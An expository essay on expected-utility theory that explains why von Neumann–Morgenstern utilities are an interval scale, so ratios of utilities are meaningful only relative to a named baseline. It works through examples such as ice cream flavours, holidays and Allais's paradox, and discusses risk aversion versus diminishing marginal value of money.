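# Whether it makes sense to say that one outcome is worth several times another in expected-utility theory

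## The expected-utility theorem and what rescaling leaves unchanged

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It represents the preferences of an agent, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software, with a utility function that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The value of a gamble is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities 10 and 4 has expected utility 7, so the agent chooses the toss over a sure outcome with utility 6.

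Economists, health researchers, moral philosophers and AI researchers all make claims that one outcome is worth several times another. Such a claim seems natural when the first outcome has utility 10 and the second has utility 1, but whether it can be true or false depends on where those numbers come from.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, recounts an objection to numerical utilities that Vilfredo Pareto and many other economists, the "ordinalists", raised about a century ago. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, their choices reveal only an order. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8, so the choices can't show that tea is twice as good as coffee. The problem is worse for expected utility, because the ranking of gambles then depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. On the first set of numbers, a sure coffee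 and a coin toss between tea and milk both have an expected utility of 2. On the second, the toss has 46 and the coffee has 0.

Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, and John von Neumann later rediscovered a simpler version, which he published with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. They looked at how the agent chooses among gambles, because those choices carry more information than choices among drinks.

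### The axioms

In this literature, a lottery is a gamble that gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supposed that an agent ranks lotteries and that the ranking obeys a few axioms, usually listed as four.

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good. Someone who cannot rank a week in Rome against $800, and who is not indifferent between them either, breaks this axiom.
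- *Transitivity.* An agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The textbook's counterexample is a traveller who picks Rome over the mountains (they frighten him), home over Rome (sightseeing bores him) and the mountains over home (staying in would be cowardly).
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between A and C is worse than B. Someone who prefers $20 to $10, and $10 to losing a finger, will give up the $10 for a shot at the $20 once the risk to the finger is small enough.
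- *Independence.* If A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A with C otherwise is at least as good as the same chance of B with C otherwise. Someone who prefers Paris to Rome also prefers a coin toss between Paris and staying home to a coin toss between Rome and staying home.

Authors list the axioms differently. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth, that the agent cares only about the final probabilities, not how many stages a gamble has. Bonanno (2015), an open-access game theory textbook, merges the first two axioms and adds monotonicity, the condition that if two gambles each give either the best or the worst outcome, the one with the higher chance of the best outcome is better.

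Continuity deserves particular attention because an agent that puts one consideration above any amount of another violates it. It is also easy to misstate. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) set out to verify the whole theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically, but printed a version of continuity that assumes only that A is at least as good as B. If B is A itself, this version requires some mixture of A and the worse outcome C to be better than A, which Li's own Claim 5.1 rules out. The strict "better than" in the statement above avoids the problem.

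### Building the scale

Li illustrates the construction with an agent who prefers a holiday in Paris to one in Rome, and Rome to a remote village. We assign the village a utility of 0 and Paris a utility of 1. To find Rome's utility, we offer the agent a choice between Rome for certain and a lottery that gives Paris with probability p and the village otherwise. The agent takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and Rome when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, the agent is indifferent between the two. This value, called the indifference probability of Rome, becomes Rome's utility. We will suppose it is 0.7.

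By Bonanno's count, the procedure takes at most m − 1 questions for m outcomes: one to get the ranking, then one for each outcome that is neither best nor worst. In his example with five outcomes, the ranking contains two ties, so one more answer (0.4) completes the scale.

So far only sure outcomes have scores, but the axioms imply that these scores also rank every lottery. Take a lottery with a 20% chance of Paris, a 50% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of the village. Rome is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, so by independence the agent doesn't mind if that gamble replaces Rome in the lottery. The total chance of Paris is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery, and the village has the remaining chance. The same substitution turns any lottery into an equally good one between the best and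 worst outcomes, where the chance of the best outcome equals the original lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The two fixed points need not be the best and worst outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* starts from any two rewards that the agent does not find equally good, assigns the worse one utility 0 and the better one utility 1, and measures other rewards against them. If the agent finds the better reward exactly as good as a coin toss between the worse reward and a third, the third must have utility 2, because half of 2 is 1. The method also gives utilities below 0. If tea has utility 1 and coffee 0, and the agent finds a sure coffee as good as a coin toss between tea and milk, then milk must have utility −1. An observer can no longer choose −8 instead, which answers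 the ordinalists.

The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and people's preferences often do not. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented hypothetical gambles to people well trained in probability. Bonanno reports that most of them preferred $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be above 89/90, and the second requires it to be below 89/90. No utility scale fits both preferences, so people who hold both have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to take ratios of. Bonanno draws the common conclusion that the theory is better read as an account of how a rational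 agent should choose than as a description of how people do.

### How much freedom is left

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, so other scales must work equally well. The second half of the theorem specifies which ones.

Suppose that u and v both represent the preferences of one agent, in the sense that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u, and also the lottery with the higher expected v. Let X be any outcome and p its indifference probability between the best outcome and the worst. Since X and that lottery are equally good, they have the same expected u:

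u(X) = p·u(best) + (1 − p)·u(worst)

and therefore

p = (u(X) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

The same equation holds with v in place of u, and with the same p, because p is a fact about the agent's choices and has nothing to do with either scale. Set the two expressions for p equal, solve for v(X), and the result is

v(X) = a·u(X) + b,

where a = (v(best) − v(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)) and b = v(worst) − a·u(worst). X appears in neither a nor b, so the same two numbers convert every outcome from one scale to the other, and a is positive because both scales put the best outcome above the worst. (Bonanno gets there by squeezing both scales into the range from 0 to 1 and showing that the results cannot differ.)

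Conversely, replacing every utility u with a·u + b, where a is greater than 0, leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged. This is called a positive affine transformation. Since the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, a lottery whose expected utility was E now has expected utility a·E + b, which is higher whenever E is higher. The constant a changes the unit and b changes the zero, and the agent's preferences are compatible with any positive a and any b.

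One can see the zero drop out of an actual choice. Bonanno imagines that Susan prefers a 25% chance of y to a 20% chance of x, with z otherwise in both cases. In terms of utility,

0.25·u(y) + 0.75·u(z) > 0.2·u(x) + 0.8·u(z),

which rearranges to u(y) − u(z) > 0.8 × (u(x) − u(z)). Bonanno uses this to predict that Susan will also take y for certain over an 80% chance of x with z otherwise. But look at the form of the inequality. If Susan prefers x to z, her choice shows that the step from z up to y is more than four fifths of the step from z up to x. It shows nothing about how far any of the three lies above zero. No choice among lotteries could, since a constant added to every utility adds the same amount to both sides of every comparison.

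### Scale types and the invariance test

Other quantities, like utility, are measured on scales that are partly arbitrary. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, introduced the standard terms for classifying scales by which of their features are arbitrary. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. On a ratio scale, such as length, only the unit is arbitrary. A 19-centimetre pencil is also 7.48 inches long, and an arm that is four times as long as the pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches. An interval scale is between these two, with an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero.

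Everyday temperature is the usual example of an interval scale. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second number is twice the first in Celsius but 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit. Stevens, in a passage reproduced in Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations*, calls it meaningless to say that one value on such a scale is twice another. He also gives the example of calendar dates, which are perhaps a better guide to utility. The year 2000 is not twice the year 1000, because the ratio changes if the calendar starts at a different point. Yet one period of time can be exactly twice as long as another, because a period is the difference between two dates and the calendar's starting point cancels.

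The proof above shows that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is measured on an interval scale, like Celsius temperature and calendar dates. In *Theory of Measurement*, Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who helped found the modern theory of measurement, distinguishes two fundamental problems. The first is to show that numbers can represent the empirical facts, and the second, which this kind of result addresses, is to find out how nearly unique those numbers are. *Basic Measurement Theory* states that whether a scale is an interval scale is a mathematical question and does not depend on the "whims and fancies" of an experimenter. An analyst therefore cannot treat utility as a ratio scale just because ratios would be convenient.

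Few other scale types were possible for utility. Narens and Luce (1986) report in *Measurement* that measurement onto the real numbers allows only three scale types with plenty of symmetry and not too much redundancy: ratio, interval, and one type between them.

Luce's *Dimensionally Invariant Numerical Laws Correspond to Meaningful Qualitative Relations* gives the usual test for meaningfulness. A numerical statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity does not change under the admissible transformations of the scale, which for utility are the positive affine transformations. "Meaningful" is a technical term here and does not imply "true". The statement that boiling water is colder than ice is meaningful because it is false on every temperature scale.

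Try the test on some sentences about utility. "A is better than B" passes, because a positive a and a shared b never reverse an order. "A has positive utility" fails, since a large negative b makes it false. "The gap between A and B is more than 5" fails because of the unit. "A is four times B" fails because of the zero. What does pass is a ratio of differences,

(u(A) − u(B)) / (u(C) − u(D)).

Replacing u with a·u + b leaves a ratio of utility differences unchanged, because b cancels in each subtraction and a cancels in the division. These ratios also contain all the information a utility function gives about size. If two outcomes serve as reference points, the distance of every other outcome from the lower one, as a multiple of the gap between the two, determines the entire utility function except for its zero and its unit.

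### Too strict, or too loose?

One may doubt that invariance is the right criterion of meaning, and the doubts come from opposite directions.

The test can look too strict, because it rejects words that a person might well use to mean something sensible. *Measurement Theory*, a note on scale types, suggests a thermometer with its zero at room temperature, so that "twice as hot" would mean twice as far from room temperature. Naming room temperature in the sentence turns the claim into a ratio of differences, which passes the test on any thermometer. The version that leaves out the reference point rightly fails, because two people with different reference points in mind will give the same words different truth values.

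The history of temperature suggests a deeper version of the same worry. When people had only the expansion of mercury to go on, it made no sense to call one temperature twice another. Later physics supplied an absolute zero, and ratios of temperature began to make sense. Perhaps utility has an absolute zero too, and we call its ratios meaningless only because we have chosen to look at choices among lotteries and ignore everything else about the agent. This is partly right, because the verdict is always relative to a body of facts. It would be more accurate to say "not settled by the agent's preferences over lotteries" than "meaningless". Someone who thinks that further facts settle the matter, such as felt intensity or strength of preference, can bring them in, but has to name them and show that they single out a zero, as physicists did for temperature.

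The objection that the test is too loose is more technical. Luce also states the criterion without numbers, calling a relation meaningful if every automorphism preserves it. An automorphism is a one-to-one reshuffling of the measured objects that preserves all the measured relations among them. Roberts, in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*, objects that one must also consider endomorphisms, which preserve the relations but may map the objects onto only some of them.

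In the holiday example, any reshuffling of the lotteries over Paris, Rome and the village that preserves preferences and probability mixtures must send the best lottery to the best and the worst to the worst, so it sends every lottery to one that is exactly as good. "Four times as good" therefore survives these reshufflings without any mention of a reference point, because the village serves as the zero. So the test allows the claim it was meant to rule out. Now take a map that replaces each lottery with a coin toss between that lottery and Paris. Independence guarantees that this map preserves the agent's preferences. A lottery with utility u moves to 0.5 + 0.5u, so utilities of 1 and 0.25 become 1 and 0.625, and their ratio falls from 4 to 1.6. Ratios of utility differences stay the same. If the test also covers maps like this one, called endomorphisms, the version without numbers again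 agrees with the test by rescaling.

Theorists have not settled on one general definition of meaningfulness. Falmagne and Narens (1983) use a notion that differs from the standard one in what they call a critical respect, though they place both close to the idea of invariance in Felix Klein's geometry. This disagreement matters little for utility, because the argument for the test needs no theory of meaning. If two scales fit all of an agent's choices equally well, and a statement is true on one and false on the other, then no choice the agent could make among lotteries can show whether the statement is true. The statement therefore cannot serve as a report of the agent's preferences, though it may have other uses.

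### A worked example

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C. If C has utility 0 and A has utility 1, then B has utility 0.25. The table compares this scale, u, with two others that represent the same preferences.

| Scale | C | B | A | A / B | (A − B) / (B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
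| v = 10 + 40u | 10 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 3 |
| w = u − 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −2 | 3 |

"A is four times B" becomes "two and a half times" on v, and on w it becomes "minus two times", which nobody would want to defend. In fact, by adding a suitable constant to u one can make the ratio of A to B come out as any number whatever except 1. (A ratio of 1 would mean that A and B are equally good, and that much the preferences do settle.)

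The 3 in the last column does not change with rescaling because it describes which gambles the agent will accept. The difference in utility between A and B is three times the difference between B and C, so an agent who holds B and can gamble it for A or C is indifferent when C is three times as likely as A, which means a 25% chance of A. The agent gambles if that chance is 26% and keeps B if it is 24%. If the agent still kept B at 26%, the ratio would not be 3.

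The same kind of check works for any four outcomes A, B, C and D. One lottery gives A with probability 1/(1 + r) and D otherwise, and another gives B with probability 1/(1 + r) and C otherwise. The agent finds the two lotteries equally good exactly when the gap between A and B is r times the gap between C and D.

The claim that A is worth "four times" as much as B can also be given a meaning if both outcomes are measured from C, because (A − C)/(B − C) is 4 in every row of the table. A speaker who had C in mind was making a claim that the agent's choices support, while a speaker who used the same words with no particular outcome in mind was not yet making a claim about the agent's preferences. So when someone says that one outcome is worth several times another, we need to find out whether they are implicitly comparing differences and, if so, which outcomes those differences are between.

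## Saying that chocolate is worth three times vanilla

People can assume a baseline in a utility calculation without noticing. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent for whom vanilla ice cream has utility 3 and chocolate has utility 8. A 50% chance of chocolate seems better than vanilla for certain, because half of 8 is 4. Adding 4 to both utilities is a positive affine transformation, so it should not change the agent's preferences. But vanilla now has utility 7 and chocolate has 12, and because half of 12 is only 6, the sure vanilla seems better.

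The mistake concerns the outcome in which the agent gets nothing. Its utility was implicitly 0 in the first calculation. A transformation applies to every outcome, so the utility of getting nothing must also rise from 0 to 4. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which is greater than 7, just as 4 was greater than 3 before.

Most people who replied to the post gave this answer, but one took vanilla and chocolate to be the only possible outcomes, so that "a 50% chance of chocolate" meant a coin toss between chocolate and vanilla. On that reading, the gamble has the higher expected utility on both scales, 5.5 to 3 and 9.5 to 7 (the comment mistakenly gives 5.4 and 9.4). Neither reading is wrong, because the original wording didn't make clear which gamble Liron had in mind.

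### The repair

Another commenter on Liron's post recommends that nobody use intuition about utilities until there are three outcomes on the table. The third outcome is the baseline. Suppose that A and B are both better than some outcome O. Then "A is k times as good as B, counted from O" means

(u(A) − u(O)) / (u(B) − u(O)) = k.

If we measure from getting nothing, k for chocolate and vanilla is 8/3, or about 2.67. The second scale gives the same value, since (12 − 4)/(7 − 4) = 8/3.

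We can turn this definition into a choice. Multiply out the fraction and divide by k:

u(B) − u(O) = (1/k) × (u(A) − u(O)),

which rearranges to

u(B) = (1/k)·u(A) + (1 − 1/k)·u(O).

The right-hand side is the expected utility of a lottery that gives A with probability 1/k and O otherwise. So, if A is better than B, the claim is true exactly when the agent finds this lottery as good as getting B for certain. In the ice cream case, 1/k is 3/8. An agent who would give up a certain vanilla for a 35% chance of chocolate, with nothing otherwise, values chocolate at more than 8/3 times vanilla, while an agent who would refuse a 40% chance values chocolate at less than 8/3 times vanilla.

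The test also shows what a very large ratio commits someone to. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, considers a gain X with utility 1,000,000 and a gain Y with utility 1. Anyone who really wants X a million times as much as Y would give up a certain Y for a 1 in 999,999 chance of X. (The entry swaps X and Y at the crucial point, but the intention is clear.) Arbital suggests that people who use such numbers probably either do not value X that highly or are not consistent expected-utility agents.

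The ratio is easy to confuse with a number of helpings. *Pinpointing Utility*, an essay on how to read utility numbers, gives the example of a day spent as a whale that is "500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day". This means that one sure sandwich is as good as a 1/500 chance of being a whale, with a normal day otherwise. It doesn't mean that the speaker would swap the whale day for 500 sandwiches, since most people would be sick of sandwiches long before finishing them. In the essay, the sandwich is also as good as a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain, so a certain sunny day is as good as a 1/150 chance of being a whale (1/500 divided by 0.3). Ratios combine in this way only if they share a baseline, which here is the normal rainy day.

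The 1/k test is limited in practice because people may not treat a stated 3/8 chance as 3/8. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, propose a method that avoids this problem but takes a few more questions. The agent gets a sum of money if some event happens, and one of two fixed prizes, a larger or a smaller, if it doesn't. Nobody needs to know the event's probability. The experimenter finds how much extra money makes up for having the smaller prize instead of the larger one, then starts from the new sum and repeats the question. Each increase in money compensates for the same loss at the same odds, so each increase must be an equal step in utility, whatever the odds are. If the sums start from zero, and vanilla is as good as the sum reached after three steps and chocolate as good as the sum reached after eight, the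 ratio is 8/3, found without asking the agent to consider a 3/8 chance.

### Changing the baseline

Suppose a bad dessert has a utility of −2. Measured from that dessert, chocolate is 10 units higher and vanilla is 5 units higher, so chocolate is only twice as good as vanilla. The agent's tastes have not changed. She still finds vanilla for sure as good as a 3/8 chance of chocolate with nothing otherwise, and as good as a coin toss between chocolate and the bad dessert.

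If the baseline has utility o, the ratio is (8 − o)/(3 − o), or 1 + 5/(3 − o). It falls towards 1 as the baseline gets worse, and it grows without limit as the baseline's utility rises towards vanilla's. The table adds two more baselines on the original scale.

| Counted from | Utility of the baseline | Chocolate ÷ vanilla | Chance of chocolate that is as good as sure vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain biscuit | 0.5 | 3 | 1/3 |
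| Nothing | 0 | 8/3 | 3/8 |
| A bad dessert | −2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Food poisoning | −97 | 1.05 | 20/21 |

So this agent can truthfully say that chocolate is worth three times vanilla, as long as she measures from the biscuit. If the baseline is better than both flavours, the ratio compares how much worse they are than the baseline. For example, if the baseline is a tiramisu with utility 13, vanilla is 10 below it and chocolate is 5 below it, so vanilla is twice as bad as chocolate.

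The agent's preferences fit all of these statements equally well, so we have to choose the baseline on other grounds. There are four common candidates.

The *status quo* is what the agent keeps if she turns everything down, so it is the natural baseline for deciding whether to accept an offer. There is also psychological evidence in its favour. Luce (1990) argues that some principles of expected-utility theory do not describe how people choose, and proposes a replacement in which the weight of a consequence depends partly on how it compares with the status quo. For people who choose this way, the status quo is more than a convenient zero point, because it affects their choices. But the status quo changes. Once the agent has the vanilla, vanilla is the status quo and its value is zero, so working out how many times as good as vanilla the chocolate is would mean dividing by zero.

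Getting nothing suits goods that one can have or lack, and as a baseline it stays the same when the agent's possessions change. It's probably the baseline most people have in mind when they compare desserts. It suits larger outcomes less well. Someone who says that one career is worth three times another can hardly be measuring from no career at all. Their baseline might be unemployment or their present job.

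*A neutral life.* Moral philosophers who compare whole lives often count from a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. A positive number then means that the life is good for that person, which neither of the previous baselines guarantees. But finding the neutral life takes a theory of what makes a life go well. Choices among lotteries can show how far other lives are from it once someone has picked it out, but they can't pick it out. (Health researchers usually count from death, which is a different thing.)

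Setting zero at the worst outcome, as in the holiday example, avoids negative numbers. *Pinpointing Utility* recommends this for self-contained problems and tries it on a choice among three horrors in hell. The least bad gets 1, the worst gets 0, and a month of roasting in a lake of fire gets about 0.999. These numbers are fine for making the decision, but they would be very misleading as a report of how good the options are, and any ratio between them changes when someone adds a worse option. In the table, adding food poisoning to the menu would change chocolate from twice as good as vanilla to 1.05 times as good.

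### Can the baseline go unsaid?

Some people would rather avoid language that invites ratios of utilities. *Terminology suggestion: say "degrees utility" instead of "utils"*, another LessWrong post, argues that "utils", a common name for units of utility, makes utility sound like a quantity that one can add up or double. The proposed replacement, "degrees utility", is meant to remind people of Celsius temperatures, which nobody tries to double.

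The worry about doubling is justified, because two people who agree about every gamble can disagree after each doubles the utility of the same outcome. Suppose one assigns utilities of 0, 3 and 8 to no ice cream, vanilla and chocolate, and the other assigns 4, 7 and 12. If both double the utility of chocolate, the first now has it at 16 and finds vanilla for certain as good as a 3/16 chance of chocolate, with no ice cream otherwise. The second has chocolate at 24, and for her the chance is 3/20.

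It is less clear whether a new word would help. One commenter thought that the mistake was rare and that private jargon would further separate the forum from academic decision theory. Another pointed out that the word "degrees" would not discourage people from comparing one person's number with another's. The proposal's author came to suspect that numbers without units might be safest, since they at least look incomplete. People also seem to manage well with calendar years, which have an arbitrary zero too, so familiarity may matter more than vocabulary.

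Alternatively, context can supply the baseline. Arbital takes roughly this position, on which an agent can want one gain twice as much as another if both gains start from the same alternative. The word "gain" already implies a starting point. When someone reading a dessert menu says "chocolate is worth three times vanilla", they normally mean compared with no dessert, and it would be pedantic to call the remark meaningless.

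The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *Pinpointing Utility* is as strict as anyone about bare numbers, and calls it a "type error" (a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing) to read anything into the size or sign of "10.3 awesomes". But it accepts "500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day", because that phrase includes a unit and a baseline. Both camps accept the same mathematics, but they disagree about how often listeners will fill in the baseline that the speaker had in mind. Liron's puzzle is some evidence for the stricter camp, since readers supplied two different outcomes for the failed gamble even though the subject was only ice cream. A sensible policy is to name the baseline unless everyone would give the same answer to "and what happens if you don't get it?"

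### Claims of a true ratio scale

All of this would be unnecessary if utility had a natural zero, as length does. When we lay two rods end to end, their combined length must be the sum of their lengths, and adding a constant to every length would break that rule. Outcomes don't combine this way. A day with two sandwiches is a new outcome with its own utility, and its gain in utility over a normal day need not be twice that of a day with one sandwich.

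The philosopher Martin Peterson devotes a section of *An Introduction to Decision Theory* to whether utility can have a ratio scale, and his own work offers a way to build one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from preferences among lotteries. Peterson instead holds that a rational agent need only consider her preferences over outcomes that are certain, and that the utilities derived from these can then generate her preferences among gambles.

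Peterson derives the sizes of utilities from the agent's uncertainty about her own choices instead of from lotteries. If the probability that she will choose salmon is 2/3 and the probability that she will choose tuna is 1/3, then salmon has twice the utility of tuna. Adding a constant to both utilities would change the predicted odds, so the zero point is no longer arbitrary.

An obvious difficulty is that people are certain about many choices, such as $30 over $20, and certainty gives no usable ratio. Peterson's solution is to compare each sum with a third object, a photograph of his late cat. Suppose he would choose $20 over the photograph with probability 1/4, $30 with probability 1/2 and $40 with probability 3/4. If the photograph has utility 1, the three sums have utilities of 1/3, 1 and 3. But then $30 has three times the utility of $20, so he should take the $20 a quarter of the time,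 even though he is certain to choose the $30. A critic in *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*, an online discussion of Peterson's proposal, asks why the method should work if the probability of taking the $30 is 1 or 3/4, but not if it is any other value.

A more sympathetic participant replies that the probabilities describe the agent before she has worked out her utilities. Once she learns that salmon has twice the utility of tuna, she will choose salmon every time, and the uncertainty that revealed the ratio will be gone. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback, because no later choice between salmon and tuna can show whether "twice" was right.

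Taken alone, the odds make the word "twice" an optional convention, not an empirical finding. We could record odds of 2 to 1 by giving salmon a score that is higher than tuna's by the logarithm of 2, and predict future odds from differences between scores. Every prediction would be the same, but the new scores would have an arbitrary zero. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* poses a similar problem about thermometers. The volume of mercury in a tube has a natural zero, but it doesn't follow that temperature has one, because a thermometer with a different liquid could give different ratios for the same two temperatures. Similarly, odds have a ratio scale, but that alone doesn't give utility one.

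The proposal does become testable if the same numbers must also rank lotteries by expected utility, as Peterson intends. In the ice cream example, the agent's preferences among lotteries fix the utilities of nothing, vanilla and chocolate as b, 3 + b and 8 + b, up to a change of unit, but leave b open. If she chooses chocolate over vanilla 12 times in 19, their utilities must be in the ratio 12 to 7, so b is 4. This only sets the zero, but the rule now predicts that she will choose nothing over vanilla 4 times in 11, which an observer can check. If she never does, the rule is wrong about her. If predictions like this kept coming true over many outcomes and lotteries, her behaviour would single out a zero.

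Peterson's invented figures for money show how demanding this is. If $20, $30 and $40 have utilities of 1/3, 1 and 3, a sure $30 must be as good as a gamble with a 25% chance of $40 and a 75% chance of $20, which pays $25 on average. Few people who hesitate over a photograph in the way he describes would also trade a sure $30 for that gamble.

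## Risky choices about money and strength of preference

Once a speaker names a baseline, "three times as good" describes which gambles an agent will accept. But people who say they want one thing three times as much as another usually mean how strongly they want it, and they may not be thinking of gambles. A ratio of utility differences stays the same whatever zero and unit are chosen, but this doesn't show that the ratio measures strength of preference.

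Suppose someone's choices among gambles all fit the utility function u(x) = √x, where x is the number of dollars she receives. The utilities of $0, $2,500 and $10,000 are then 0, 50 and 100. She is indifferent between $2,500 for certain and a coin toss that pays $10,000 or nothing, because both have an expected utility of 50. The increase in utility from $0 to $2,500 equals the increase from $2,500 to $10,000, whatever zero and unit we choose for the utility scale.

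Perhaps extra money matters less and less to her, so that she wants the first $2,500 as much as the next $7,500. Call this explanation diminishing value. Or perhaps she wants every dollar equally, and therefore wants the next $7,500 three times as much as the first $2,500, but dislikes risk enough to give up a lot of money on average to avoid it. Call this one risk aversion. (Economists often use "risk aversion" for any tendency to prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff, whatever the cause. Here it means only the dislike of risk itself.)

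Observing more of her choices between gambles can't show which explanation is right. Let v(x) stand for how much she wants a sum x. If diminishing value is right, v(x) = √x and she ranks lotteries by E√x, the expected value of √x. If risk aversion is right, v(x) = x and we can suppose that she ranks lotteries by (E√x)². Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so she would always choose the same lottery under both rules.

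The squared rule may look like a trick, but it describes a recognisable kind of person. For a sure sum, it just returns the sum. For a lottery, a standard identity about variances gives

(E√x)² = E(x) − Var(√x),

so she starts from the average payoff and deducts a penalty that depends on how spread out the outcomes are. The coin toss pays $5,000 on average, the penalty is $2,500, and $2,500 is left.

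We could also say that she wants each dollar *more* than the one before, with v(x) = x², and ranks lotteries by (E√x)⁴. Any increasing function v will work if we adjust the rule for lotteries to match. Amartya Sen and John Weymark used this device in a dispute about adding up different people's utilities.

None of this contradicts the proof that utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The proof covers only functions whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does. For this person, x is not such a function, because the coin toss has an average of $5,000 and she finds it no better than a certain $2,500. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is therefore √x on either explanation. Whether this function also measures how much she wants things remains open.

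### From Bernoulli to von Neumann and Morgenstern

Diminishing value is by far the older explanation. In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn (1988) traces it to the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle that Nicholas Bernoulli devised in 1713. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible stopping point adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet most people would sell a ticket to play for a small sum. In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed that people value money by its usefulness to them, which he took to be the square root of the amount. On that assumption a ticket is worth a little under $6. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli gave a similar solution in which the value of money is the logarithm of a person's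 total wealth.

Both men started from the value of money, and their rule for gambles was a further claim about how to use that value. But the puzzle is weaker evidence for diminishing value than it seems. Someone who wants every dollar equally and follows the squared rule will also sell the ticket for a little under $6.

Bernoulli's account makes sensible predictions about large sums. Fishburn gives the example of a single wager with equal chances of winning $21,000 and losing $20,000. On the logarithmic scale, a person should refuse if their wealth is below $420,000 and accept if it is above. If the stakes are divided by 200, so that a coin toss wins $105 or loses $100, the threshold falls to $2,100. Someone with $100,000 who refuses this smaller bet must have some other reason, because gaining or losing about $100 barely changes how much another dollar is worth to them.

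Von Neumann and Morgenstern used Bernoulli's formula but gave it a different foundation. Fishburn explains that their axioms concern only which lotteries an agent prefers, not how strongly. They derived the rule of taking expected values, which Bernoulli had assumed. Fishburn writes v for Bernoulli's function and u for theirs, and points out that the two agree on the order of sure outcomes but need not agree on anything else. A person's ranking of lotteries by expected u may be quite different from the ranking by expected v.

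Economists took about a decade to sort this out. Fishburn blames the word "utility", which had long meant psychological satisfaction, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's terse statement of their axioms. They left out the proof of their theorem until the second edition of 1947, and it was hard to follow. The old meaning of utility also remained attractive. Vickrey (1945) proposed using people's reactions to risk to measure marginal utility, the value of a little more money, and hoped that this would help with questions such as the distribution of income. But if people refuse gambles only because they dislike risk, a government cannot learn from their refusals whether an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many.

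Fishburn credits several writers with clearing up the confusion, including Jacob Marschak in 1950, Robert Strotz in 1953, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957 and William Baumol in 1958. Baumol called von Neumann and Morgenstern's function "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". On a cardinal scale, the sizes of differences carry information, as they do on interval and ratio scales. The function is cardinal in this sense, but it comes entirely from people's answers about which options they prefer.

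According to Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, most economists came to accept that the new scale is unique up to the choice of zero and unit but is not the measure of goodness that nineteenth-century economists had been looking for. Some disagreed, including John Harsanyi. The misreading also persisted. Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, gives as one reason for going back to the original text that misleading statements about the theory kept appearing.

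*Preference*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, sets out an argument that rational agents should maximise expected utility. One premise is the theorem that an agent who obeys the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function. The argument also assumes, without support from the theorem, that this function is the agent's *true* utility function, meaning that it represents how much she wants each outcome.

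One possible support for this view is the chapter's suggestion that we ascribe desires to people mainly to explain what they do. If I got out of bed, my sense of duty was stronger than my desire to stay there, and it would be baffling to claim the opposite without further explanation. This is a good reason to treat choices as evidence about motives. But such a choice shows only which motive was stronger, not by how much, and both explanations account for the behaviour in the coin toss. Diminishing value is the simpler explanation, since it needs only one function and no separate attitude to risk, but whether people are that simple is a psychological question.

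A defender of diminishing value might object that risk is another thing the agent wants to avoid, so it belongs in the description of the outcomes. In the chapter, an outcome must settle everything that matters to the agent. If she hates to gamble and lose, "nothing after a lost gamble" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". Suppose she wants every dollar equally and finds a lost gamble as bad as losing $5,000. The coin toss then has an expected value of half of 10,000 minus half of 5,000, or 2,500, so she again finds it as good as a sure $2,500.

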